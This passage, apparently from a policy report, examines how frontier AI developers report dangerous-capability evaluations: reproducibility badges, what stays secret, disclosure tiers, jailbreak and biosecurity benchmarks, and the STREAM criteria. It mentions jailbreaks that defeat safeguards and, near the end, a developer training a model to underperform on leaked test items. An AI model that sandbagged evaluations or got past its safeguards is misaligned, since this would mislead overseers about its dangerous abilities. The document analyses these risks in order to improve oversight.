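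Muttakin and colleagues offer the best evidence so far that degrees of documentation matter, though they don't break the results down by badge. They looked for three omissions: the system a package needs, the other software it depends on, and the versions of that software. Packages with none of these gaps ran 79% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one gap and 8% for those with all three. These details correspond closely to the RMM's axes for environment and versioning, so a good grade on those axes might well predict a successful run. The link may look stronger than it is, because the same two people ran the packages and judged the documentation, and they may have searched harder for gaps when a run failed.

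### What a badge certifies, and who decides

Badges have been most reliable about what someone checked before awarding them. The open-data badge required data in an open repository, and Kidwell's team found data for every article with the badge. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) cites similar evidence that ACM's "Available" badge is associated with long-term availability. However, one of the three artefacts in Angermeir's sample with only that badge had already disappeared.

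Running code is a stricter test, but it doesn't verify the published numbers. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that authors could submit working code with plausible output while their paper reports a different, more favourable run. It also describes a 2023 panel of systems researchers who agreed that artefact review should concentrate on making work available and reusable, not on confirming exact numbers. That goal makes sense for researchers who want to build on each other's code, but it is less useful to a regulator, who mainly needs to know whether a reported score is right.

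Reviewers also have little guidance on what counts as a pass. According to *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026), ACM's criteria describe what each badge represents but not how to verify it. Reviewers have to decide for themselves whether a result that differs from the published one still supports the paper's claim.

Second-hand reports about security conferences differ on whether artefact review helps. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* cites a study of machine-learning papers at four security conferences over a decade. About 18% of the papers came with working code, and setting up review committees made no statistically significant difference. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites research that found higher rates of successful reproduction with artefact review at leading security conferences. Both findings could be true, since a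 committee might improve the artefacts it reviews without persuading more authors to submit them.

ACM has a badge for a successful rerun, "Results Reproduced", but Siddiq and colleagues list none among their 63 badged papers, and Angermeir and colleagues found none in their sample. The poor results above therefore concern badges for sharing data or for artefacts that passed a review, and they are little evidence of how well a badge for a rerun would work.

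At *Psychological Science*, authors largely graded themselves. They filled in a form confirming that they had provided "sufficient information for an independent researcher to reproduce" all their results, and the journal might then check that the data existed. The reruns showed that many of them were wrong, though not necessarily dishonest. People who know their own analysis well can easily overlook a step that a stranger would need to be told about. The rules were also unclear, because the journal asked for analysis code in its guidelines but did not mention it on the form. In a note published with Crüwell's study, the editor apologised for the discrepancy and announced a clearer form. Several authors added missing material once they learned of the audit.

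An AI developer grading its own model report could make the same honest mistakes, and would have commercial reasons to grade generously as well.

Crüwell and colleagues suggest that journals check reproducibility during peer review instead of relying on a form. *Psychological Science* now has a separate "Computational Reproducibility" badge. According to *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025), the badge requires reproduced results and step-by-step instructions. Such checks take time. Hardwicke's team spent a median of seven hours on a few paragraphs of each article, and one computer-systems conference needed 98 reviewers in 2025 just to examine artefacts.

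## What must stay private, and for how long?

The teams that reran badged papers had access to the files, but frontier developers keep many of the equivalent files private. Their reasons include the risk of theft and the risk of helping someone build a weapon. Some of these reasons stop applying when a developer fixes a flaw or retires a test, but others have no obvious end.

### Why developers withhold each kind of material

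Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to answer harmful requests. The weights also hold much of the commercial value of the company's research. Outside testers seldom need a copy, because they can query the model on the developer's own computers. The weights may not be safe even on those computers. RAND, a research institute, grades the protection of weights from 1 to 5. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* story that places both companies at or just below level 3, which is enough to stop criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes what level 5 would require, starting with things that take years to plan, such as buildings and hardware. Weights need protection until the developer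 chooses to release them, or until equally capable open models leave a thief with little to gain.

Keeping the weights secret does not fully protect a model's abilities. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports a warning from three US security agencies about distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's outputs. Distillation also gives developers a commercial reason to withhold full test logs, particularly those that include the model's reasoning.

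Developers also guard their know-how, such as training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines five levels of security for this knowledge and lists 44 ways an attacker might obtain it. The report explains that know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is not all in one place. Each organisation decides which insights deserve protection, so a developer can't cite the framework as a reason to withhold a particular detail, such as the hardware a test ran on.

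Test items stay private mainly to prevent contamination. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that publishing items also makes it harder to show that a model did *not* train on them. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, handles this in its general safety test by splitting more than 24,000 prompts per language into a public practice set and a private official set. Once nobody uses a test for scores, contamination no longer matters, and the developer can publish the items so that others can judge their quality. But items that contain hazardous information remain unsafe to publish even after the test is retired.

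A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they would do it, and which steps an AI model could help with, so a complete one could serve as a plan for an attack. In software security, *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) argues that companies should publish theirs after removing unsuitable material. It concedes that attackers might notice a threat the company had missed, but judges that the benefits far outweigh the dangers. That reasoning suits software because a company can patch a flaw once someone points it out. People remain susceptible to a virus until there is a vaccine or some other defence, so a biological threat model may have to stay private until then.

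Details of how testers elicit a model's full ability would also show criminals how to do it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that competing companies and countries share an interest in some research on testing for dangerous capabilities, but warns that methods for eliciting *more* dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The details also have commercial value, because scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps) that helps a model in a test can improve a product too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that companies may show outside evaluators how their scaffolding works if they care more about accurate tests than about exposure. Keeping a technique secret serves no purpose once it is widely known or newer models no longer need it.

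A specific vulnerability, such as a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, has the clearest time limit on secrecy, because the developer can describe it after fixing it. This doesn't work for open models, because the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

Training data can help evaluators infer which dangerous abilities a model may have learned and whether the developer removed hazardous material. It could also help a rival or a criminal train a similar model. Its commercial value may fade over time, but a collection chosen to teach a model about dangerous pathogens would remain hazardous.

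### The Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts 18 kinds of information into tiers by audience. The brief reflects discussions among the Forum's member companies and outside experts. It covers both information hazards and "attention hazards", where publicity makes more people aware that they could misuse AI. Asterisks mark the kinds of information whose tier may depend on the result.

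| Tier | Who may see it | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; scientific domain; high-level evaluation methods; methods for public benchmarks; participant profile; models tested\*; task examples\*; analysis methodology\*; key high-level findings\*; results on public benchmarks; study limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key vendors | Fully specified threat models\*; in-depth evaluation methods; detailed analysis and interpretation of results\*; high-level model enhancements\* |
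| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific model vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

Public reports under Tier 1 can be fairly informative. A developer that uses a benchmark should publish one sample question, with any hazardous detail such as the name of a virus removed. It should also report the score and, for studies with human participants, how well the humans did. For public benchmarks, it should report the methods and results in full.

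The tiers are only rough guides to who sees what. The Forum wants threat models for the gravest dangers to stay mostly private, even within trusted networks. Tier 3 access can extend beyond the developer to an outside evaluator or national security agency, which may see private test items if its decisions depend on them. A footnote also allows developers to share some of these datasets through trusted networks. The Forum would keep training data private but suggests that developers could disclose what they left out, such as virology papers.

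The experts disagreed most openly about "model enhancements", the Forum's term for elicitation techniques such as scaffolding and fine-tuning. Many wanted them in Tier 1, because a reader cannot interpret a score without knowing how hard the developer tried to raise it. Others feared that publication would draw attention to dangerous abilities and help people misuse them. Because there was no consensus, the Forum chose Tier 2 and suggested in a footnote that developers could still publish the number of hours they spent or general principles such as the use of tools. The boundary is unclear because the tier list restricts "high-level" enhancements to trusted networks, while the footnote would let the public see high-level descriptions. The number of hours is also weak evidence, because a team can spend a long time on the wrong techniques.

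Vulnerabilities are the only item for which the Forum says when secrecy might end. A developer may share the details more widely after patching the flaw or after a preset time, "e.g., 12 months". The deadline prevents a developer from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it. But the Forum offers no evidence that the danger has usually passed after 12 months. The developer may have withdrawn the affected model by then, yet the same attack may still work on its successor. A safer rule would require the developer to try the attack on its current models before the deadline and to explain any extension.

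The Forum called the tiers preliminary, and its list of publications showed no successor by September 2026. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, its members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. This network is narrower than Tier 2 because it consists of member companies, and the Forum was only planning a trial with outsiders, starting with other AI companies. It may be more open in what members can share, because the tiers keep unpatched vulnerabilities out of trusted networks and the Forum does not say whether the companies had patched the ones they shared.

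### Two benchmarks and their release rules

Two benchmarks from 2026 show how researchers apply such distinctions to files. For the MLCommons benchmark, released in October, Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first as written and then reworded as jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) tested whether five commercial systems would reveal dangerous biomedical knowledge with 480 prompts.

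| | MLCommons | BioDisclose |
|---|---|---|
| Public | An overall grade for each system; results by hazard and by type of attack, averaged across systems; scoring rules; the automatic grader's error rates | Summaries of the scenarios; redacted prompt templates; scoring rules; code; results for each system in each area of biomedicine |
| For approved reviewers | The attacks used, the rewritten prompts, code, full responses and the grader's settings | Unredacted high-risk prompts, operational details and the most dangerous responses |

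Maple and colleagues do not publish how each system performed on each hazard, and how long these results stay private depends on the hazard. For most hazards, the results are not yet accurate enough, because the benchmark has only 24 original requests per hazard and its automatic grader makes more errors than its designers want. MLCommons plans to publish these results once it can give margins of error. For weapons of mass destruction and similar threats, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all systems. Child sexual exploitation received equally close scrutiny, but child-safety experts advised that results for individual systems would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, so MLCommons expects to release them eventually.

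BioDisclose already publishes the type of figure that MLCommons withholds. Its pathogen biology results name each system and give the share of prompts it answered in detail, which ranges from 0% to 56%. These results can help customers avoid the weakest system, but they can also help attackers choose it. Neither project tested which effect is larger.

Zhu and colleagues decide which model responses to release based on severity. They graded each response on a four-step scale: refusal, general explanation, detailed answer, or complete procedure. Refusals and general explanations are mostly safe to share after screening. Detailed answers (809 of the 2,400 responses) may need redaction, and complete procedures (57 responses, or 2.4%) stay out of the public release. Researchers can release the grades without the text, so outsiders can recalculate the published rates without reading dangerous answers.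 To check whether the grades are right, outsiders have to apply for access, with a stated purpose and a plan for protecting the data.

MLCommons also reserves its full evidence for authorised auditors and researchers. Reviews of this evidence so far include one by a member organisation, which examined the attack code.

### When secrecy depends on the result

Eight of the Forum's 18 items have an asterisk, and footnotes allow developers to withhold parts of two more, the exact field of biology and the participants' profile, depending on the results. The results matter because "We tested model X on virology" is harmless if the model did badly, but shows a criminal which model to use if it did very well and has weak safeguards. The Forum is inconsistent about models that are already on the market. In one passage it recommends naming them so that outside experts can help reduce the danger, but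 in another it recommends withholding the name of any model with a seriously exploitable flaw.

Even when developers withhold a result, outsiders can learn from the decision to withhold it. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 evaluations produce results that cross a capability threshold. Developers withhold all 100, along with 180 of the other 900 (20%) for ordinary reasons such as protecting test items. A withheld result then has a 36% chance (100 of 280) of being a crossing, compared with 10% for a result picked at random. None of the published results are crossings, so outsiders can rule those out.

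If *p* is the share of results that cross the threshold and *w* is the share of the others that developers withhold, the chance is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*w*). With *p* at 10%, it changes as follows:

| Other results withheld | Chance that a withheld result is a crossing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

The more open a developer is about its harmless results, the more its silence reveals. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) proves a similar point about forecasters who may or may not learn that a colleague agrees with them. If a platform always reveals agreement, its silence means disagreement, but if it conceals agreement and disagreement equally often, its silence is uninformative. A developer could likewise withhold 20% of crossings and 20% of everything else, but it would then have to publish 80 of the 100 crossings. To hide every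 crossing without its silence revealing any, it has to hide every other result too.

Outsiders don't know these percentages, so a suspicious reader will treat every gap as a crossing, while a trusting one will assume that the developer is protecting its test items. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) summarises the economic theory that such silence should be rare, because if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the good ones do so and buyers assume the worst about the rest. In practice this often works only partly. With safety evaluations, good reasons for secrecy make the problem worse, because a developer hiding an embarrassing result can give the same explanation as one protecting a hazardous test item.

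A developer may also want to hide a crossing because of what competitors would infer from it. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can prove it has found a dangerous capability. A public warning helps others defend themselves, but a rival may also take it as a sign of the laboratory's progress and speed up. The laboratory issues the warning only if its benefit exceeds the cost of preparing it plus the expected loss from the rival's reaction. A laboratory with a valuable lead has more to lose, so it stays silent more often.

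The following numbers are invented but satisfy Ding's equations. A warning is worth 2 to any laboratory, and the cost of preparing one is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 5. The rival speeds up after half of all warnings, and when it does, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. The advanced laboratory therefore expects to lose 1 by issuing a warning, which leaves a gain of 1, so it issues one only if preparation costs less than that. This happens 20% of the time. The less advanced laboratory expects to lose 0.5, so it issues a warning if preparation costs less than 1.5, which happens 30% of the time. If 60 of every 100 dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, the public learns of 12 of those 60 and 12 of the other 40.

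Ding's result is theoretical, and the public record can't show whether any real warning changed a competitor's plans. But if the model is roughly right, the developers whose findings matter most have the strongest commercial reason to withhold them. In the model, adding a confidential warning channel makes the rival less likely to react to each public warning, because some advanced laboratories warn privately instead.

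### Deciding before the test

A developer can avoid much of this by choosing the tier before it knows the result. For example, it could commit to publishing each test's name and whether the model crossed the threshold, and to giving the prompts and logs only to reviewers, whatever the outcome. Withholding the logs would then reveal nothing about the result. The Forum suggests something close to this when it says that developers who find that a model crossed the threshold could publish only the overall level of risk. But it puts an asterisk on "key high-level findings", so even that statement is optional.

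Anthropic's announcement that Claude Mythos 5.1 may have crossed its CB-1 threshold shows that a developer can publish such a finding without the dangerous details. If a developer considers even the finding too sensitive, it can withhold that type of result for every model, as MLCommons does with each system's results on each hazard. MLCommons already had preliminary results when it consulted outsiders about its release plan, so it did not commit to this rule in advance. But the rule covers all eight systems, so readers can't infer anything about a particular system from a missing figure.

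*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers what a developer could tell the public about a confidential assessment by outside experts. The developer could reveal nothing, confirm only that the assessment took place, publish a rating, or publish some findings along with its planned response. Revealing nothing may make developers more willing to let assessors in. Confirming only that the assessment took place doesn't reveal what the assessors found. A standard rating allows comparisons between companies if the assessments are similar enough. Committing to any of these options beforehand can prevent outsiders from drawing conclusions from what the developer withholds. But revealing nothing works only if outsiders don't expect a result, and they will notice if a developer reports a virology score for every model and then omits one.

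The main objection to a fixed tier is that tests can have unexpected results. A routine evaluation might uncover a new way to make a weapon, and an earlier promise shouldn't force the developer to publish it. A fixed tier therefore needs an exception, and someone other than the developer should help decide when it applies.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure for deciding what to withhold. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would record who could misuse the material, how they could do so, and how much harm they could cause. It would also record whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level of disclosure applies, and when to reconsider. If the knowledge is proprietary, a company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team, but any claim that a method reduces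 catastrophic risk would still need a named external reviewer. A public log would list the type of material withheld, the review date and the names of those who signed. Anyone could appeal to a new committee, at least half of whose members would be new to the case.

The review date addresses a weakness in the Forum's tiers, which set an end date only for vulnerabilities. Navaie also includes delayed release as one of four levels of disclosure, alongside full publication, redacted publication, and controlled access. Under delayed release, the developer would announce immediately that it was withholding something and why, then release the material once the risk had fallen. A developer could combine delay with controlled access by showing material to reviewers now and to the public in a year.

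Navaie's log could itself reveal an alarming result if developers add entries only after such results. They could reduce this problem by logging routine restrictions before the test begins, so that only entries made after unexpected results would stand out.

### Claims that a model lacks an ability

Some experts told the Forum that developers should disclose more of everything when they claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. One reason is that publication is less risky if the model really lacks the ability. The other is that outsiders need more detail to check such a claim, especially if the developer uses it to justify a release.

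The second reason is stronger. Poor elicitation can hide an ability, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests generally can't rule out a harmful capability. Readers therefore need the elicitation details most when a developer reports that its model is safe. The Forum restricts these details to Tier 2, but publishing them is less dangerous after such a report, since the techniques failed to produce anything harmful.

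The argument that publication is safer holds only if the model really lacks the dangerous ability. If the testers missed it, a detailed report could show others where to look and which approaches to skip. Some material is also sensitive regardless of what the model can do. A hazardous test item is still hazardous when the model gets it wrong, and publishing even a harmless item would contaminate the test for the next model.

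Publishing more about reassuring results also brings back the problem of informative silence. If developers publish elicitation details only when a model falls short of a threshold, readers will infer from missing details that a model crossed it. To prevent this, developers would have to publish the headline finding in every case, so that readers learn nothing more from the missing details.

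## What can be published without weights or test items?

A developer can describe an evaluation in detail without releasing the model or the questions. It can state how many questions the test had, who wrote the answer key, how it prompted the model, how many times it ran the test and how well human experts did. This information lets outsiders judge how much to trust the score, though they can't rerun the test with it.

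*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what such a description should contain for chemical and biological benchmarks, which are tests with a fixed set of items. Eight researchers, two of them from SecureBio, wrote it with advice from 23 outside experts, including some from AI companies.

### STREAM's six groups of criteria

| Group | Criteria | What the model report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and type of attacker the test concerns; which scores would rule the ability in or out; one example item with an answer |
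| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and type of items; who wrote and checked the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Exact model version; safeguards active during the test; prompts, tools, sampling methods and resource limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; margins of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
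| Baseline performance | 5 | The human experts' number, qualifications, scores and working conditions, or the reason for having no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence behind it; results that would have changed it; a forecast for the next few months; how long staff had to consider the results before release; notable disagreements |

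Not every criterion applies to every test. Of the nine criteria on test construction, three apply only to tests with human graders and three only to tests with automatic graders. On baselines, a report answers either three questions about the human experts or two about why it has no human baseline. An open-ended test with human graders and a human baseline therefore has to meet 23 of the 28 criteria.

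Some seemingly fussy criteria guard against known errors. Automatic graders tend to favour answers from their own family of models, so a report should name the grading model and state whether anyone checked its marks against human experts' marks. If the experts in the baseline had too little time or no reason to try hard, their scores will be low and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

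Meeting the minimum for a STREAM criterion earns half a point, and giving further details earns the full point. For reporting uncertainty, the minimum is a margin of error, and full credit also requires the number of runs. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer that only cites a paper containing the experts' scores gets no credit for them. STREAM's designers consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

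The standard's made-up examples show why elicitation details matter. In one, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with additional scaffolding. With the scaffolding, more generous resource limits and the best of five answers counted, it scores 63.7%. In another, a developer treats any score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested. Under that rule, the developer could rule out the ability using either of the first two scores, but not the third. The third score may overstate the model's ability, since an attacker would not know which of five answers to trust, but readers can judge that only if the report explains how the developer got it.

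The Frontier Model Forum would also show elicitation methods only to trusted networks. STREAM lets a developer leave out a sensitive detail without losing points if the report confirms that an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, has seen that specific information, and if that party provides an attestation about it. For instance, a developer could publish the number of jailbreaks it tried and show the jailbreaks themselves to the institute. For elicitation, the institute should attest that the work was rigorous, not just that it received a file.

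Developers with similarly high STREAM scores can therefore differ widely in how much they disclose to the public. A developer that publishes its prompts can earn the same point as one that shows them only to a single institute. Anyone using the scores to regulate disclosure would have to record who saw the material behind each point.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could earn full marks for an easy test with a faulty answer key by describing both flaws candidly, while a well-designed test could earn almost none if it were poorly reported. STREAM itself warns against using its grades to judge whether a model is safe. It also can't detect false statements. It cites Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests as a reason for openness, but a company willing to falsify its results could also give false answers on a checklist. Some criteria depend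 on the developer's candour because they apply only if it had a particular problem to disclose, and outsiders often can't tell whether it did.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM criteria to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM and found that grading still required some subjective judgment. For most tests, two of them graded separately before the whole group settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. The model reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have been following it. But the reports were among the most detailed of their time, and a sample of all developers would probably have done worse.

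Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met in at least one. No single test came close to meeting 16. Gemini's best-documented tests at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and Claude's met 11 of 23. In OpenAI's report, a test of laboratory protocols met 11 of 20, and a set of long-form questions about biological risk met 8 of 22.

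All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but each left out something that another contained:

| | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the test | Pick the one correct answer | Pick every correct answer | Pick the one correct answer |
| Human experts' score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence interval | No | No | Yes |

On the easier version of the virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress in virology. SecureBio later gave both models the harder version, which it recommends, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio published that recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not following it. But OpenAI could have warned readers in the report that the format affects the score, as it did for the laboratory protocol test, whose format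 it had changed.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The virology comparison favours the model, because the experts had taken the harder version of the test. Even so, Google could have found and cited the experts' scores with little effort and without exposing any test items.

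No report met the other seven criteria, which include giving an example item, describing elicitation in full, and stating which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Stating those results need not reveal anything dangerous. In STREAM's invented example, a developer agrees in advance to raise its risk rating if at least three of five things happen, such as the model beating the experts' average on two or more benchmarks or testers getting past its safeguards at least 40% of the time. Anthropic had published a threshold for each test, but not how the results would combine to support a higher or lower rating. Developers may reasonably prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole, but Reed and colleagues suggest that they could still publish an indicative set of warning signs beforehand and explain any later change of mind.

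### A model report from September 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published sixteen months after the Claude 4 report, includes much of what STREAM requires for the virology test, such as who made it, the type of question and the experts' score. It also includes two earlier models' scores under both the old and the new implementation, so readers can see how the change in method affected the scores, which they could not do from the o3 report.

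The main omission is that the text accompanying the virology score does not specify which model checkpoint produced it. STREAM lets a developer describe its checkpoints once for the whole report, as long as the developer labels each test with the checkpoints used. A few words would fix the omission without revealing the weights or the questions.

The card also gives a weak threshold, the human experts' average. Mythos 5.1 and two earlier Claude models all scored more than twice that average, so passing it no longer distinguishes one model from another. Unlike STREAM's strongest thresholds, it also does not rule the dangerous ability in or out.

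In interpreting its results, Anthropic states its conclusion about the CB-1 capability threshold and acknowledges doubts about one test's automatic grading. It also reports that the chemistry experts gave conflicting ratings of the model's help. STREAM's first version doesn't cover these ratings because it applies only to benchmarks, but the experts' disagreement is as useful to readers as the agreement statistics that STREAM requires for graded tests.

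### What one example item can show

The Claude 4 report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Reed and colleagues point out that this description reveals little. Readers can't tell whether the questions asked for facts or plans, or whether a correct answer needed exact technical detail or only a summary. A single example question would have cleared up much of this.

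Developers can redact a test item and still show what kind of task it sets. STREAM's model example is a question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen, the trait and almost the entire answer blacked out. A reader can still see that the answer must be a written laboratory procedure with four required parts, and that the question assumes access to a high-containment laboratory. The developer adds that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty and that its level of detail is typical.

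The reader has to take those last two statements on trust, and can't check a blacked-out answer for mistakes. One example also reveals little about the quality of the other questions. Suppose 10 of the 33 questions have a wrong answer key. A random example has a 30% chance of being one of them, and a developer choosing its own example is unlikely to pick a bad one. Five random examples would have an 86% chance of including at least one, but publishing them would disclose 15% of the test.

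Contamination is less of a concern when a developer publishes one item instead of the whole set, because it can drop that item from future scoring and lose little. To avoid choosing a flattering example, the developer could let an outsider draw the item at random and then redact it. The example would still mainly show what type of task the test contains. Someone has to read the unredacted items to check whether the answer keys are right.

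### Scores with and without safeguards

Because a refusal lowers a test score just as ignorance does, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test and report both versions of a model. "Pre-mitigation" means without safeguards, and "post-mitigation" means with the refusal training and filters that users encounter. The two results together give four possible situations:

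| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Lacks dangerous abilities** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Has dangerous abilities** | May be safe on the company's own servers if the weights are secure and the safeguards hold | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

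Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models rarely refused. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that an automatic filter flagged as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

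| Model | Accuracy on chemistry | Complied with unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky if judged by accuracy alone, although GPT-4o complied far more often. Refusals alone make o1 look the same as Gemini, but anyone who got past the safeguards would get much better chemistry answers from o1. The models are old and the numbers are rough, since 10–15% of 39 requests is only four to six, but the distinction between accuracy and refusals does not depend on the exact figures.

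One objection is that a developer needs only one sound argument for releasing a model, so if it can show either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the safeguards reliably block it, the other test seems unnecessary. Bowen and colleagues reply that both results help in planning for later models and for the worst case. That doesn't refute the objection for a single release, but each argument has a typical way of failing. Testers may have missed an ability through poor elicitation, and someone may find a new jailbreak soon after release. Reporting both results gives readers some idea of how bad it would be if one argument failed.

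Few developers compared versions of a model with and without safeguards in early 2025. OpenAI did so in its report on o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but did not report how often it still refused. Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. Labels such as "low-refusal" and "without guardrails" are hard to interpret unless the developer also publishes a refusal rate.

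Removing safeguards doesn't always reveal a model's full ability. STREAM notes that o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training that stopped the refusals also damaged the model. A reader who wants to know the most the model can do needs the higher of the two scores.

Anthropic's current products would suit this kind of reporting. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards, like the 5.1 versions. Scores for a helpful-only checkpoint, Mythos and Fable would show, respectively, what the model can do, what approved customers can get from it and what everyone else can get.

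Publishing such scores is risky because attackers can learn from a large gap between them how much they could gain from a jailbreak. Where this is a concern, Bowen and colleagues would accept a public statement of whether the model crossed a threshold, with the full results going to a government body that writes a public summary.

### Omissions that secrecy does not explain

In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, most of them unrelated to weapons. They checked whether each record included the settings needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, they looked only for the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, they looked for three more settings.

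Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, so at least 93% lacked both. Publishing a model's temperature and maximum length would not help anyone build a weapon or steal the model, and would not contaminate a test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, Ghosh and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

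These figures describe only what reached the project's database, which draws on leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers' contributions. A setting that a developer published may count as missing if the importers did not capture it. The project also found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation, but that figure calls for more caution. Many of the recommended details come from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, which had matching entries for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median partly measures gaps in that collection.

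*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), already covers such basic details, advising evaluators to specify the configuration they tested, document their methods and report uncertainty.

Missing settings matter more when nobody else has run the test. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the database, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. With full settings, a reader could start to work out whether such a gap came from the set-up or from an error. Independent results were more common for safety benchmarks than for tests of agents, but anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark. Only someone given access by the developer or the test's owner can produce a second score on a private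 virology test.

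## Can technical means check a result while both sides keep their secrets?

Rerunning a private test requires putting the model and the test items on the same computer, and neither owner wants the other to own that computer. A developer that hands over its weights may lose control of them, and an evaluator that sends its items to the developer's servers has to trust that nobody will keep a copy.

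Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a mutual privacy problem, which arises when the evaluator needs something the developer hides and the developer needs something the evaluator hides. Developers rarely need the test items, but they want assurance that evaluators are keeping to the agreed rules, and the easiest way to get it is to watch what the evaluators type.

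Evaluators usually test a closed model through the developer's online interface, which keeps the weights secret but exposes every test item to the developer. Some companies promise not to store certain customers' requests, but an evaluator can't confirm that they keep this promise. Because of this risk, the owners of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, gave OpenAI's o3 model only a "semi-private" set of problems and held back the fully private one.

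Leaked test items usually raise a model's score, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation the developer may prefer a low one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knows the items could train its model to underperform on them. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the official emissions test because its procedure was public. STREAM cites the same scandal as a reason for openness. The two lessons are compatible because a developer can report its methods fully without knowing an outside evaluator's questions in advance.

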